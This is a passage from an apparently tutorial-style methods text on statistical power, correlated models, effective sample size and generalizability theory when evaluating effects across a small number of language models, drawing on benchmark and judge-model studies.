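In the first section, the running example had a power of 31%, assuming the researchers knew the variance components. Power drops to about 25% when they have to estimate them. Unlimited questions, wordings and runs would raise it to 29%.

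### The smallest possible p-value

The t-test assumes that the gains are roughly normally distributed across models, which nobody can check with 4 values. A sign-flip test, like the one Xia and colleagues applied to 15 benchmarks, assumes only that each model's gain would be as likely to be negative as positive if the instruction had no effect. The p-value is the share of all sign combinations that give an average gain at least as far from zero as the observed one.

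With M models, there are 2^M possible combinations of signs. The observed combination and the one with every sign reversed always count towards the two-sided p-value, so it is at least 2/2^M. This minimum is 0.125 for 4 models, 0.0625 for 5 and 0.031 for 6. A study with 5 models therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level with this test, even if the instruction raises every model's accuracy by 40 points. Researchers who test five hypotheses and lower their threshold to 1% to compensate need at least 8 models.

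Suppose the 4 models gained 3, 4, 4 and 5 points. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.002 and the sign-flip test gives 0.125. They differ only because the t-test assumes the gains are normally distributed. Under that assumption, the close agreement between the gains is evidence that very different gains are rare.

With more models, even a test that ignores the size of the gains can be convincing. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) studied sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". After such a sentence, language models more readily treat a noun in the next sentence as the object of the verb, as if the mistaken first reading still influenced them. For a second type of misleading sentence, the effect was positive in 19 of 22 models. If positive and negative results were equally likely, a split at least that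 uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies. That calculation treats the 22 models as independent, though many come from the same few families.

### Few stimuli and few models

The same limit applies to psychology experiments in which many people respond to a few words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny first derived it in 2014. If the number of stimuli stays fixed, adding participants does not guarantee that a study will eventually have adequate power, though many researchers assume it does, as they write in a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). A meta-analysis in one field found that studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

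Their main illustration is an experiment that shows each participant two sets of stimuli and looks for a medium-sized difference between the sets. With 8 stimuli that account for 30% of the variance in responses, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20%, however many people take part. With 32 stimuli the maximum is about 70%.

The formula is symmetric in the two samples, so it also applies when there are many questions but few models. In the running example, the maximum power with 4 models is 29% (see the table above).

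The limit is much lower when researchers cannot test each model under both conditions. In the running example, every model answers with and without the instruction, so differences in overall ability cancel out. A comparison of reasoning models with other models has no such pairing. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, comparing 5 reasoning models with 5 others gives a standard error of at least √(100/5 + 100/5) = 6.3 points. For the same reason, Judd and colleagues advise researchers to test every participant and stimulus under both conditions where they can.

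They also point out that a more homogeneous sample increases power but narrows the claim. If the running example covered only large chat models and their gains had a spread of 2 points instead of 4, 4 models would give a margin of 3.2 points instead of 6.4. The conclusion would apply only to large chat models.

Having few judge models can also limit reliability. Anand measured how reliably benchmark scores separate AI systems when a language model does the grading, on a scale where 1 means that the scores reflect only real differences between the systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge needed 77 questions to match the reliability of two judges grading 30. A single judge could not reach 0.80, a common standard for reliability, with any number of questions, because each judge consistently favours some systems over others and adding questions does not remove that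 bias.

### The average, the next model and the share of models

"The instruction helps language models" can mean that it helps on average, that it will help the next model someone tries, or that it helps most models. A study with few models gives different amounts of evidence for each of these claims.

For the next model, the researchers need a prediction interval. The next model's gain differs from the true average with a variance of 16, and the average over M tested models differs from it with a variance of 16/M. The two errors are independent, so they add:

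margin for the next model = t × 4 × √(1 + 1/M)

With 4 models, the margin is 3.18 × 4 × 1.12 = 14.2 points. The researchers measured an average gain of 4 points, so the interval runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 18. Adding models narrows the interval only to a limit, because the next model will still differ from the average by about 4 points. Even with unlimited models, the margin would be 7.8 points and the interval would include losses.

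Estimating the share of models that benefit requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a fraction p of all models benefit, the probability that all M randomly chosen models do is p^M. When all M benefit, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on p is the value at which p^M = 0.05. For 4 models it is 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. So an effect that appears in 4 out of 4 models could still be absent or reversed in half of all models.

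| Models tested | Margin for the average (points) | Margin for the next model (points) | Lowest plausible share if all benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±6.4 | ±14.2 | 47% |
| 10 | ±2.9 | ±9.5 | 74% |
| 16 | ±2.1 | ±8.8 | 83% |
| 59 | ±1.0 | ±8.1 | 95% |

The lower bound falls when some models are exceptions. Ding's result held in 19 of 22 models (86%), but that is compatible with a true share as low as 68%. These bounds treat the models as independent random draws, and would be weaker still if the models were related.

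In a small study, every model tested can also easily benefit from an instruction that makes some other models do worse. In the running example, if the true average gain is 4 points, about one model in six does worse with the instruction, but there is still about an even chance that four randomly chosen models all benefit.

Researchers often report how many models showed a significant effect, but that number depends heavily on the study's precision. In the running example, a single model's gain has a standard error of 2.04 points for a claim about similar questions and wordings. A model with a true gain of 4 points would reach significance only half the time. If all four models had that true gain, the researchers could expect to find a significant effect in about two of them, and might wrongly conclude that the instruction works on some models and not on others.

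Ding reports that the main effect was positive in all 22 models on the first set of sentences, and that the interval excluded zero in 21 of them. Those intervals come from resampling the sentences. The interval for the average over models uses the same resampled sentences for every model, which correctly accounts for all the models having seen the same material. It therefore supports a claim about new sentences for those 22 models. The evidence about other models is that the effect was positive in 22 out of 22, which puts the share of models with a positive effect at 87% or more if the 22 are a fair sample.

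### Correlations across models

When researchers ask whether two benchmarks agree, or whether larger models are more honest, each model is a single data point. Asking the models more questions makes each point more accurate but doesn't increase the number of points.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined how developers validate a new benchmark by correlating its ranking of models with that of an established one. They used results from more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. The correlation between the same two benchmarks varied across small random sets of models, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. The correlation between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models. The researchers recommend comparing benchmarks on at least 10 models, preferably more, chosen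 at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods.

Ten models is a low minimum. When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of Spearman's rank correlation for M models is 1/√(M − 1), which is 0.50 for 5 models, 0.33 for 10 and 0.27 for 15. With 10 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. With 5 models, only identical or exactly reversed rankings are significant.

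Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, chose 15 models partly because of that advice. They ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on all 15 and compared the rankings. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation was 0.25. They note that, for a particular pair of tests, a standard error of 0.27 is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but too large to distinguish weak agreement from none. Averaging over the 28 pairs reduces the error less than averaging 28 independent estimates would, because every pair uses the same 15 models. They therefore also recomputed the average with each model left out in turn (the jackknife), in addition to computing intervals by resampling the test items.

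Ding's study shows that a correlation can change as models are added. He predicted that models with a stronger effect in their word probabilities would also show a stronger effect in the text they write. The rank correlation was 0.81 in the 8 models available when he made the prediction, which is significant at the 5% level, but it fell to 0.48 across all 12 models he tested and was no longer significant.

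Published correlations don't always come with the number of models used to compute them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks and accepts benchmark pairs with as few as 5 models in common. For a single pair with 5 models, a correlation of 0.73 would have a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.98. The median over many pairs is less uncertain, but the correlation for an individual pair may mean very little.

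The range of models matters as well as the number. If a study includes both very small models and the most capable ones, almost any two tests of ability will rank them similarly. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks correlated less across models with neighbouring ranks than across models drawn from the whole range. A high correlation across a wide range therefore doesn't show that two benchmarks agree about the best few models, which is often what someone choosing a model needs to know.

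### Trends across models

METR, a research non-profit, produced the best-known trend fitted across models. It gives AI models software tasks and times how long people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) plots the logarithm of this horizon against release date for frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

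To calculate that interval, Kwa and colleagues resampled families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, and then runs, but kept the same models in every resample. The unit is therefore the task family. The interval describes how much the trend for these models might change with different tasks, but not how much the trend might change with different models.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's method formally, with tasks as draws from a distribution and the AI models as fixed. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the statistical model does not assume the exponential growth seen in the results.

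When the models are held fixed, the slope looks more certain than the individual horizons. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR (2026) warned readers to take those error bars seriously. Much of this uncertainty is shared by all models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon. If every horizon is multiplied by the same factor, the line moves up but doesn't get steeper.

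In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. METR (2026) explains that its intervals describe how the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks.

The announcement lists new horizons for seven models, from the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In a rough calculation with the model as the unit, a straight line through the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of about 138 days. The scatter of the seven models around that line gives a 95% interval of about 111 to 181 days. This interval is somewhat wider than METR's, and its uncertainty comes mostly from a different source, so an interval that allowed for both new tasks and new models would be wider than either.

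The same line gives a prediction interval for the next model. For a model released in February 2026, it predicts a horizon of about 7 hours, with an interval from 2 to 25 hours. METR (2026) measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. This is well inside the interval, but the interval runs roughly from the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, to twice that of Opus 4.6. Seven models are enough to establish that horizons are growing quickly, but not to predict the horizon of a particular release precisely.

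Kwa and colleagues separately resampled the models to see how much the choice of models affected a forecast of when AI would complete month-long tasks. They had little confidence in the faster trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven frontier models.

Resampling cannot correct for how the models were selected. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers not to treat the published list as a complete record. METR has limited capacity, skips some releases and tends to prioritize models that matter for assessing risks from autonomous AI. If it is more likely to measure models that seem unusually capable, the trend line will be too high, and if that preference has grown stronger over time, the line will also be too steep.

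A small number of models also leaves the shape of the trend uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, found a doubling time of 4.3 months when it assumed exponential growth, close to METR's figure, but the data could not show whether growth was exponential or followed some other curve. The trend's shape also depends on the scale used. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same size on the usual graph.

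### When a few models are enough

Some fields get reliable results from very small samples. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) contrasts social psychology, where many participants each complete a few trials, with psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, where a few participants each complete many. The psychophysics design works when people differ little compared with the size of the effect. A language model study with 4 models and thousands of questions has the same design and can work when the same is true of its models.

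If the instruction in the running example raised accuracy by 16 points on average, with the same spread of 4 points, the gain would be 8 standard errors with only 4 models. A study with 4 models has about 76% power when the effect is twice the spread, so a slightly larger effect gives the usual 80%.

It is hard to tell from so few models whether the effect is uniform. The gains of 3, 4, 4 and 5 points have a standard deviation of 0.8, but with only 4 values the true spread could plausibly be as large as 3 points, or 3.7 times the estimate. Four similar models from one developer would also show similar gains even if models in general did not. Earlier studies of similar instructions on other models can give better evidence of uniformity than these 4 models.

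One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something holds for every model. If a developer says that the instruction never reduces accuracy, a clear loss in one model refutes it, and the unit of replication for establishing that loss is the question rather than the model. In the persuasion study, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two tests and last on another, which shows that a high rank on one persuasion test does not guarantee a high rank on the others. The tests scored a refusal as zero, so a low rank may reflect unwillingness to persuade rather than inability.

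Researchers who search for a counterexample have to allow for the number of models they test. If the instruction has no effect on any of 20 models, independent two-sided tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of showing at least one significant loss. Researchers should retest the model that appeared to do worse, using new questions.

A claim about specific, named models doesn't require a sample of models. For example, a hospital that has licensed two models and wants to know which one summarises its records better should test only those two, on as many records as is practical.

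## When the models are related to one another

The model term described so far is correct only if every model is an independent draw. Researchers who test 12 models may well take 4 from each of 3 developers. A developer tends to reuse its training data and methods, and often builds several models on one base model. If something in a developer's training makes one of its models respond unusually well to a request for a check, its other 3 models probably will too. The study then has only 3 draws of whatever differs between developers, although it has 12 draws of whatever differs between one developer's models.

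### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have known about this difficulty since 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies in cross-cultural comparisons are not independent cases, because they share histories and adopt each other's customs. Linguists have the same problem with languages. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2025) gives the example of a worldwide correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. The correlation looks very strong, but languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds both cluster in Australia, Oceania and the Americas. Within each large region the trend is weak, and in some regions it is reversed. A correlation between size and honesty across 12 language models could arise in the same way if one developer's models happened to be both larger and more honest.

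Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, describe remedies that linguists have tried. One is to keep a single language from each family, but this discards most of the data, and languages that seem unrelated may still share an unidentified ancestor. Matthew Dryer instead divided the world into five large areas and accepted a result only if it appeared in all five. If each area were equally likely to go either way, all five would match a prediction by chance 1 time in 32. With three developers in place of the five areas, all three would match 1 time in 8. Biologists used to sample species in similar ways, but they now mostly keep all the species and account for the family tree in their statistics.

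Language models can also be related through fine-tuning or distillation. A fine-tuned model inherits traits from its base model, while a distilled model is trained on another model's answers, which can come from a competitor. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of distillation's effects, found that Kimi-K2 used software tools in a way exceptionally similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two models come from different developers.

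### The effective number of models

Suppose that the effect under study has variance σ² across models, and that the effects on any two of the M models have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/M) × (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The last factor is Kish's design effect again. Independent models would give the same variance if their number were

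effective number of models = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes among several attempts at one problem. For any ρ between 0 and 1, adding models raises the effective number towards 1/ρ but never past it, because Mρ is less than 1 + (M − 1)ρ.

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, calculated how many independent models their five small models were equivalent to. They asked each model whether some 65,000 Linux software packages had anything to do with cryptography. All five gave usable answers on 63,529 packages, and 8.2% of those answers were "yes". If the models had answered independently, the number of "yes" answers per package would have had a variance of 5 × 0.082 × 0.918 = 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, or 3.1 times as large,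 so the five models were equivalent to 5/3.1 = 1.6 independent ones. The average correlation between two models' answers, ρ, was about 0.52, since 3.1 = 1 + 4ρ.

At a correlation of 0.52, 10 models would be equivalent to 1.76 independent ones, and 100 would be equivalent to 1.91. Adding more models cannot raise this number above 1/0.52 = 1.92. Hirsch and colleagues round the correlation to one half, which puts the limit at 2, and conclude that three to five models provide most of the possible benefit.

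Their correlation is between votes, however, and models can agree because they are right. Five models that classified every package correctly would have a correlation of 1, and the formula would count them as one model. Researchers have to look at the errors alone to see how much models repeat each other's mistakes.

### Correlated errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The data cover 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% they would have reached by picking wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have more options, the figures were 42%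 and 13%.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. The table shows how much each characteristic raised agreement on wrong answers, in percentage points, with the other characteristics held constant.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
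| Same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the developer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. More accurate models deviated from human ratings in significantly more similar ways, but models from the same developer did not.

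Accurate models might agree on wrong answers partly because the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 models making rough numerical estimates. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause of the shared errors. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

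Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine judge models from seven developers. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The only two pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, barely above the 0.39 for other pairs. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Choosing judges from different developers therefore does little to make their votes independent.

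Variants of a single model are more alike than models from different providers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) identified 12 families of three to eight variants on Hugging Face's leaderboard. If the leaderboard drew new questions, the scores of two variants in the same family would have a median correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for two models from different providers. But the correlation depends on which score is used and what is resampled. For one set of five variants that Yang and Chen trained, it was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores. It rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the benchmarks instead of single questions.

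Yang and Chen examine how much a developer gains by testing many variants privately and publishing the best, as Meta did with 27 variants of Llama 4. They calculate that 27 related variants offer as many chances of a lucky top score as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.56, one of the values they consider, the formula for an average would give an effective number of only 1.7. An effective number calculated for the best of several scores therefore should not be used for an average, or vice versa.

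### Similar errors and similar effects

Shared errors matter when combining models' votes, because the vote is wrong if most of the models make the same mistake. The running example is about a separate question, how much an instruction changes accuracy. Two models could miss the same 60 questions, yet the instruction could raise one model's accuracy by 8 points and leave the other's unchanged. Two other models could have few mistakes in common and both gain 4 points.

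A mistake that a model makes both with and without the instruction cancels out of the model's gain. If the instruction helps all the models on the same questions, that similarity is part of the question term. The ρ in the model term has to be the correlation between the gains of two models from the same family, which cannot be inferred from Kohli's 0.39.

This ρ also excludes any response that all models share, whatever their family. That response is part of the average gain the researchers are trying to measure, and it becomes a problem only if their claim extends beyond current models. Dryer worried that the whole world might be a single linguistic area, in which case a feature found almost everywhere could reflect a remote common history instead of a tendency of human language. Similarly, if all developers train on much the same web text, a gain in all 12 models could come from that text.

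The evidence on whether related models show similar effects is limited and mixed. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how 100 adjectives in the prompt affected the accuracy of five models. Rankings of the adjectives by size of effect had a correlation of 0.44 between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, and close to zero between models from different developers. But the two OpenAI models often responded in opposite directions. For example, "academic" produced the largest gain for o3 and the largest loss for GPT-4o mini. Most of the published effects for these two models are below 1 point and were measured on only 285 questions, so some of the pattern may be noise.

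*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five prompting techniques on an older and a newer model from each of three families. The effects varied with both the developer and the generation of the model. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, and sometimes made it worse, while the newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from worked examples.

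*Jagged Judges* (2026) compared how the stability of nine models' judgments varied across six levels of testing. Most pairs of models from the same developer had similar profiles, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.89, but a Grok model and GPT-5.2 were just as similar, at 0.86. Two Gemini models were the least similar pair, at 0.32. These correlations are imprecise because each compares only six levels. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models and found few clear similarities in which prompts worked best. One was between DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which come from different developers.

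A reasonable first guess is that models from the same developer will respond alike, but measuring how alike they are requires data on the effect being studied.

### Twelve models in three families

Suppose the researchers in the running example test 12 models, 4 from each of 3 developers. The gain still has a variance of 16 squared points across models, of which 9 come from differences between families and 7 from differences between models in the same family. With unlimited questions, wordings and runs, the variance of the mean gain is

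9/3 + 7/12 = 3.58 squared points

and the standard error is 1.89 points. Treating the 12 models as independent would give 16/12 = 1.33 squared points and a standard error of 1.15.

The effective number of models gives the same answer. Two models in one family share the family's deviation, so the correlation between their gains is 9/16 = 0.56. Models in different families are uncorrelated, so the design effect depends only on the 4 models in each family and equals 1 + 3 × 0.56 = 2.69. The 12 models therefore count as 12/2.69, or about 4.5, independent models.

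The interval widens even more than the standard error because the t multiplier also grows. Twelve independent models would have 11 degrees of freedom and a t multiplier of 2.20, so a measured gain of 4 points would have an interval from 1.5 to 6.5. Three families have 2 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.30, so the interval for the same gain runs from −4.1 to 12.1.

If the claim covers only models from these three developers, family is a fixed factor and its term drops out. The standard error is then √(7/12) = 0.76 points.

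### Choosing models from more families

The table compares ways of choosing models for a claim that extends to other developers, using the same variances.

| Families | Models per family | Effective number | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.31 | ±9.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.89 | ±8.1 |
| 3 | unlimited | 5.3 | 1.73 | ±7.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.63 | ±4.2 |
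| 6 | 2 | 7.7 | 1.44 | ±3.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 12.0 | 1.15 | ±2.5 |

Six models from six developers give a narrower interval than any number of models from three developers. With one model per family, researchers don't need to know how the variance divides between and within families, because the spread of the gains already includes both parts. A second model from the same family is useful mainly for finding out how similar models within a family are.

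These margins assume that the estimated variances equal the true ones, which is unlikely with three families. In the example with 12 models, the true standard error is 1.89 points, but in 95% of such studies the estimate from the three family averages would fall between 0.3 and 3.6 points. In about 15% of studies, the family averages would be so close together that the usual estimate of the family variance would be zero or negative. A significance test for differences between families would miss them almost half the time, even though they account for more than half of the variance. A non-significant result is therefore a poor reason to treat the 12 models as independent.

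The clustered standard error that Miller uses for questions about a shared passage does not solve this. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for such corrections. It warns that tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models, each treated as a group. With three equal families and the usual multiplier of 1.96, the false-alarm rate would be about 25%.

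Counting families also requires knowing which models are related, and developers don't always disclose this. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses methods from genetics to estimate how models are related, and it correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral models whose descent was already public. Researchers can use such a method to look for hidden relatives before counting two models as separate families.

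## Dividing a budget among models, wordings, questions and runs

Models from new developers make a study more informative, but so do new questions and wordings, and one budget has to pay for them all. The best split depends on how much the effect varies across each factor, which researchers rarely know in advance. They can estimate it from a small trial version of the study and then calculate how precise each larger version would be:

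1. Run a small crossed pilot, with several runs of every combination of model, wording and question.
2. Estimate the variance component of each factor.
3. Put the components into the variance formula with the numbers of models, wordings, questions and runs in each candidate design, which gives its projected standard error.
4. Price the designs, and choose the most precise one within the budget or the cheapest one that is precise enough.

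### The pilot

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 questions, 3 wordings and 5 runs, which takes 450 calls to one model. If the study will make a claim about models in general, the pilot also needs several models. For the running example, a pilot with 4 models, each tested with and without the instruction, would take 3,600 calls, or 15% of the full study.

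Crossing the factors separates their effects. If each model answered different questions, nobody could tell whether a large gain came from the model or from its questions. The repeated runs separate run noise from interactions. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that with only one answer per combination, a model that is unusually good at a particular question looks the same as one that made a lucky guess.

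The components come from comparing averages. Each model's gain in this pilot is an average over 450 pairs of answers, so run noise alone would give the four gains a variance of 2500/450 = 5.6 squared points. If their actual variance is 21.6, the remaining 16 is the model component. The other components come from similar subtractions.

To predict the standard error of a new design, researchers divide each variance component by the number of separate draws it would have, which for an interaction is the number of combinations. If the gain in the running example also varied between combinations of model and question with a standard deviation of 15 points, the squared standard error would increase by 225/(4 × 200) = 0.28, and the standard error would rise from 2.75 to 2.80 points.

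### Generalizability theory

This procedure comes from generalizability theory, a standard approach in educational testing that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory treats a student's mark as one of many the student could have received with other questions or examiners, or on another day. The student is the object of measurement, and the questions, examiners and days are facets, or sources of error. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to compare designs.

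A decision study often aims for a certain generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in marks that reflects real differences between students:

coefficient = variance between students / (variance between students + error variance)

What counts as error depends on the decision. An examiner who marks everyone harshly can make a student fail but doesn't change the ranking, while an examiner who is harsh only on some students can change both who passes and how students rank. Messing draws the same distinction for language models. A wording that lowers every score equally matters for deciding whether a model is at least 80% safe, but not for ranking models.

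### Doubling one factor at a time

Doubling any one factor in the running example raises the number of calls from 24,000 to 48,000. The table shows the resulting margins for a claim about models in general and for a claim about the 4 tested models. The margins include the t correction and are calculated as if the estimated components were the true ones.

| Change | Standard error, models in general | 95% margin | Standard error, these 4 models | 95% margin |
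|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | ±6.3 | 1.88 | ±4.2 |
| Runs, 5 to 10 | 2.73 | ±6.3 | 1.85 | ±4.1 |
| Wordings, 3 to 6 | 2.60 | ±6.0 | 1.66 | ±3.3 |
| Questions, 200 to 400 | 2.54 | ±6.2 | 1.56 | ±3.9 |
| Models, 4 to 8 | 2.33 | ±4.9 | – | – |

Doubling the number of models, wordings or questions halves that factor's variance term and the small run term, so doubling the factor with the largest term lowers the standard error most. For a claim about models in general, that factor is models. Adding models also lowers the t multiplier, which narrows the interval further.

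For the 4 tested models, doubling the questions lowers the standard error most, but doubling the wordings gives a narrower confidence interval because the t multiplier is large with only 3 wordings. When any factor has only a few levels, researchers should compare projected margins of error as well as standard errors.

### A better design for the same number of calls

The original design uses its 24,000 calls inefficiently. Using a call for a new question reduces the run term as much as using it for a rerun, and it also reduces the question term. New wordings and new models likewise reduce their own terms as well as the run term, so one run of each combination of model, wording and question is enough unless reruns are much cheaper.

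With one run, the best crossed design makes the model, wording and question terms equal. If one term were larger than another, researchers could lower the total by moving calls to the factor with the larger term. In the running example, the terms are about equal with 12 models, 3 wordings and 333 questions, which gives a standard error of 2.02 points. Using 12 models, 5 wordings and the original 200 questions gives a slightly larger standard error, 2.08 points, but a slightly narrower interval, ±4.2 points instead of ±4.4, and requires no new questions. Both designs assume that the 12 models come from different developers.

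The main study doesn't have to be fully crossed. Suppose the 12 models each answer 1,000 questions once with the instruction and once without, and each of the 5 wordings is used for 200 of the questions. The number of calls is still 24,000, but the standard error falls to 1.66 points because the researchers no longer use calls to repeat every question in every wording.

Calls rarely all cost the same. If 4 additional models cost four times as much per call as the original 4, adding them to the original design would cost as much as increasing the questions from 200 to 1,000. Adding the models would still be better, because it would give a margin of ±4.9 points instead of ±6.1 and would not require writing 800 more questions.

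Messing compared 360 designs for a safety test in which judge models decide whether answers are safe. Going from one wording and one judge to three of each would cut the projected standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. His full design, with 5 wordings, 3 judges and 8 runs, would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

In his simulations with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using the next call for a new question helped most until the pool of 200 ran out. After that, strategies with a single wording stopped improving, but adding wordings kept reducing the error, eventually to about half.

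### Components measured on real tasks

The components in the running example are invented, and measured ones vary so much between tasks that a plan that suits one task can be wrong for another. The table gives the shares that Messing found on MMLU and the safety test, and those that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* found when 12 models listed uses for a plastic bottle. That study used 10 prompts, ran each model 100 times with each prompt, and measured the originality of the ideas and their number (fluency).

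| Task | Larger components | Share from prompts | Shares refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | Questions, 72.2% | 2.7% | the average score |
| Safety verdicts | Choice of judge, 43.8%; question-by-judge interaction, 16.7% | not among the largest | the average score |
| Originality of ideas | Choice of model, 40.9% | 36.4% | a single response |
| Number of ideas | Choice of model, 51.3%; runs, 33.7% | 4.2% | a single response |

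Prompts mattered nearly as much as models for how original the ideas were, but very little for how many there were, even though both measures came from the same responses. The creativity prompts also differed more than wordings usually should. Some gave the model a creative persona or a worked example, which arguably sets a different task. Messing's wordings were meant to be equivalent. He excluded a fifth MMLU wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers to it were cut off. If he had included it and marked those answers wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

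On other tasks, the choice of model and prompt matters less. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. Model and prompt together reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in the mismatch between ratings and learning. Trying more models and prompts would therefore do little to help find a combination whose ratings track learning well.

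### Shares of different totals

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because some are shares of the variance of an average and others are shares of the variance of a single response. In the running example, a single difference has a variance of 2,920 squared points, of which models contribute 0.5% and runs 86%. In the variance of the mean gain, models contribute 53% and runs 3%. Someone who planned from the first pair of figures would add more runs, which would barely reduce the variance of the mean gain.

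In an April 2026 version of Messing's paper, the interaction between question and judge was the largest component of the variance of a single score on the safety test, at 43.9%. That share falls to 16.7% for the average score because a judge's odd verdicts on particular questions largely cancel out, while a judge's general leniency affects every question.

The same conversion can be applied to the creativity results. Runs account for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of a single response, but only about 0.01% of the variance in the average over all 12 models, 10 prompts and 100 runs. About half of the variance in that average comes from prompts and most of the rest from models. These figures don't include variance between questions, because every prompt asked about a plastic bottle. To make a claim about creativity with everyday objects, a researcher would need a new pilot with several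 objects.

For planning, the variances themselves are more useful than percentages, because researchers can put them into the formula for any design. A percentage of an average's variance applies only to the design that produced it.

### The ceiling with a single judge

Benchmarks graded by a model show what can go wrong when the whole budget goes to questions. Anand treats the AI system under test as the object of measurement, and questions and judges as facets. When systems share the same questions and judges, the error variance of a system's score is

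system-by-question variance / questions + system-by-judge variance / judges + system-by-question-by-judge variance / (questions × judges) + run variance / (questions × judges × runs)

With one judge and unlimited questions, only the system-by-judge term is left, which comes from each judge's lasting preferences among systems. The generalizability coefficient therefore cannot exceed

variance between systems / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

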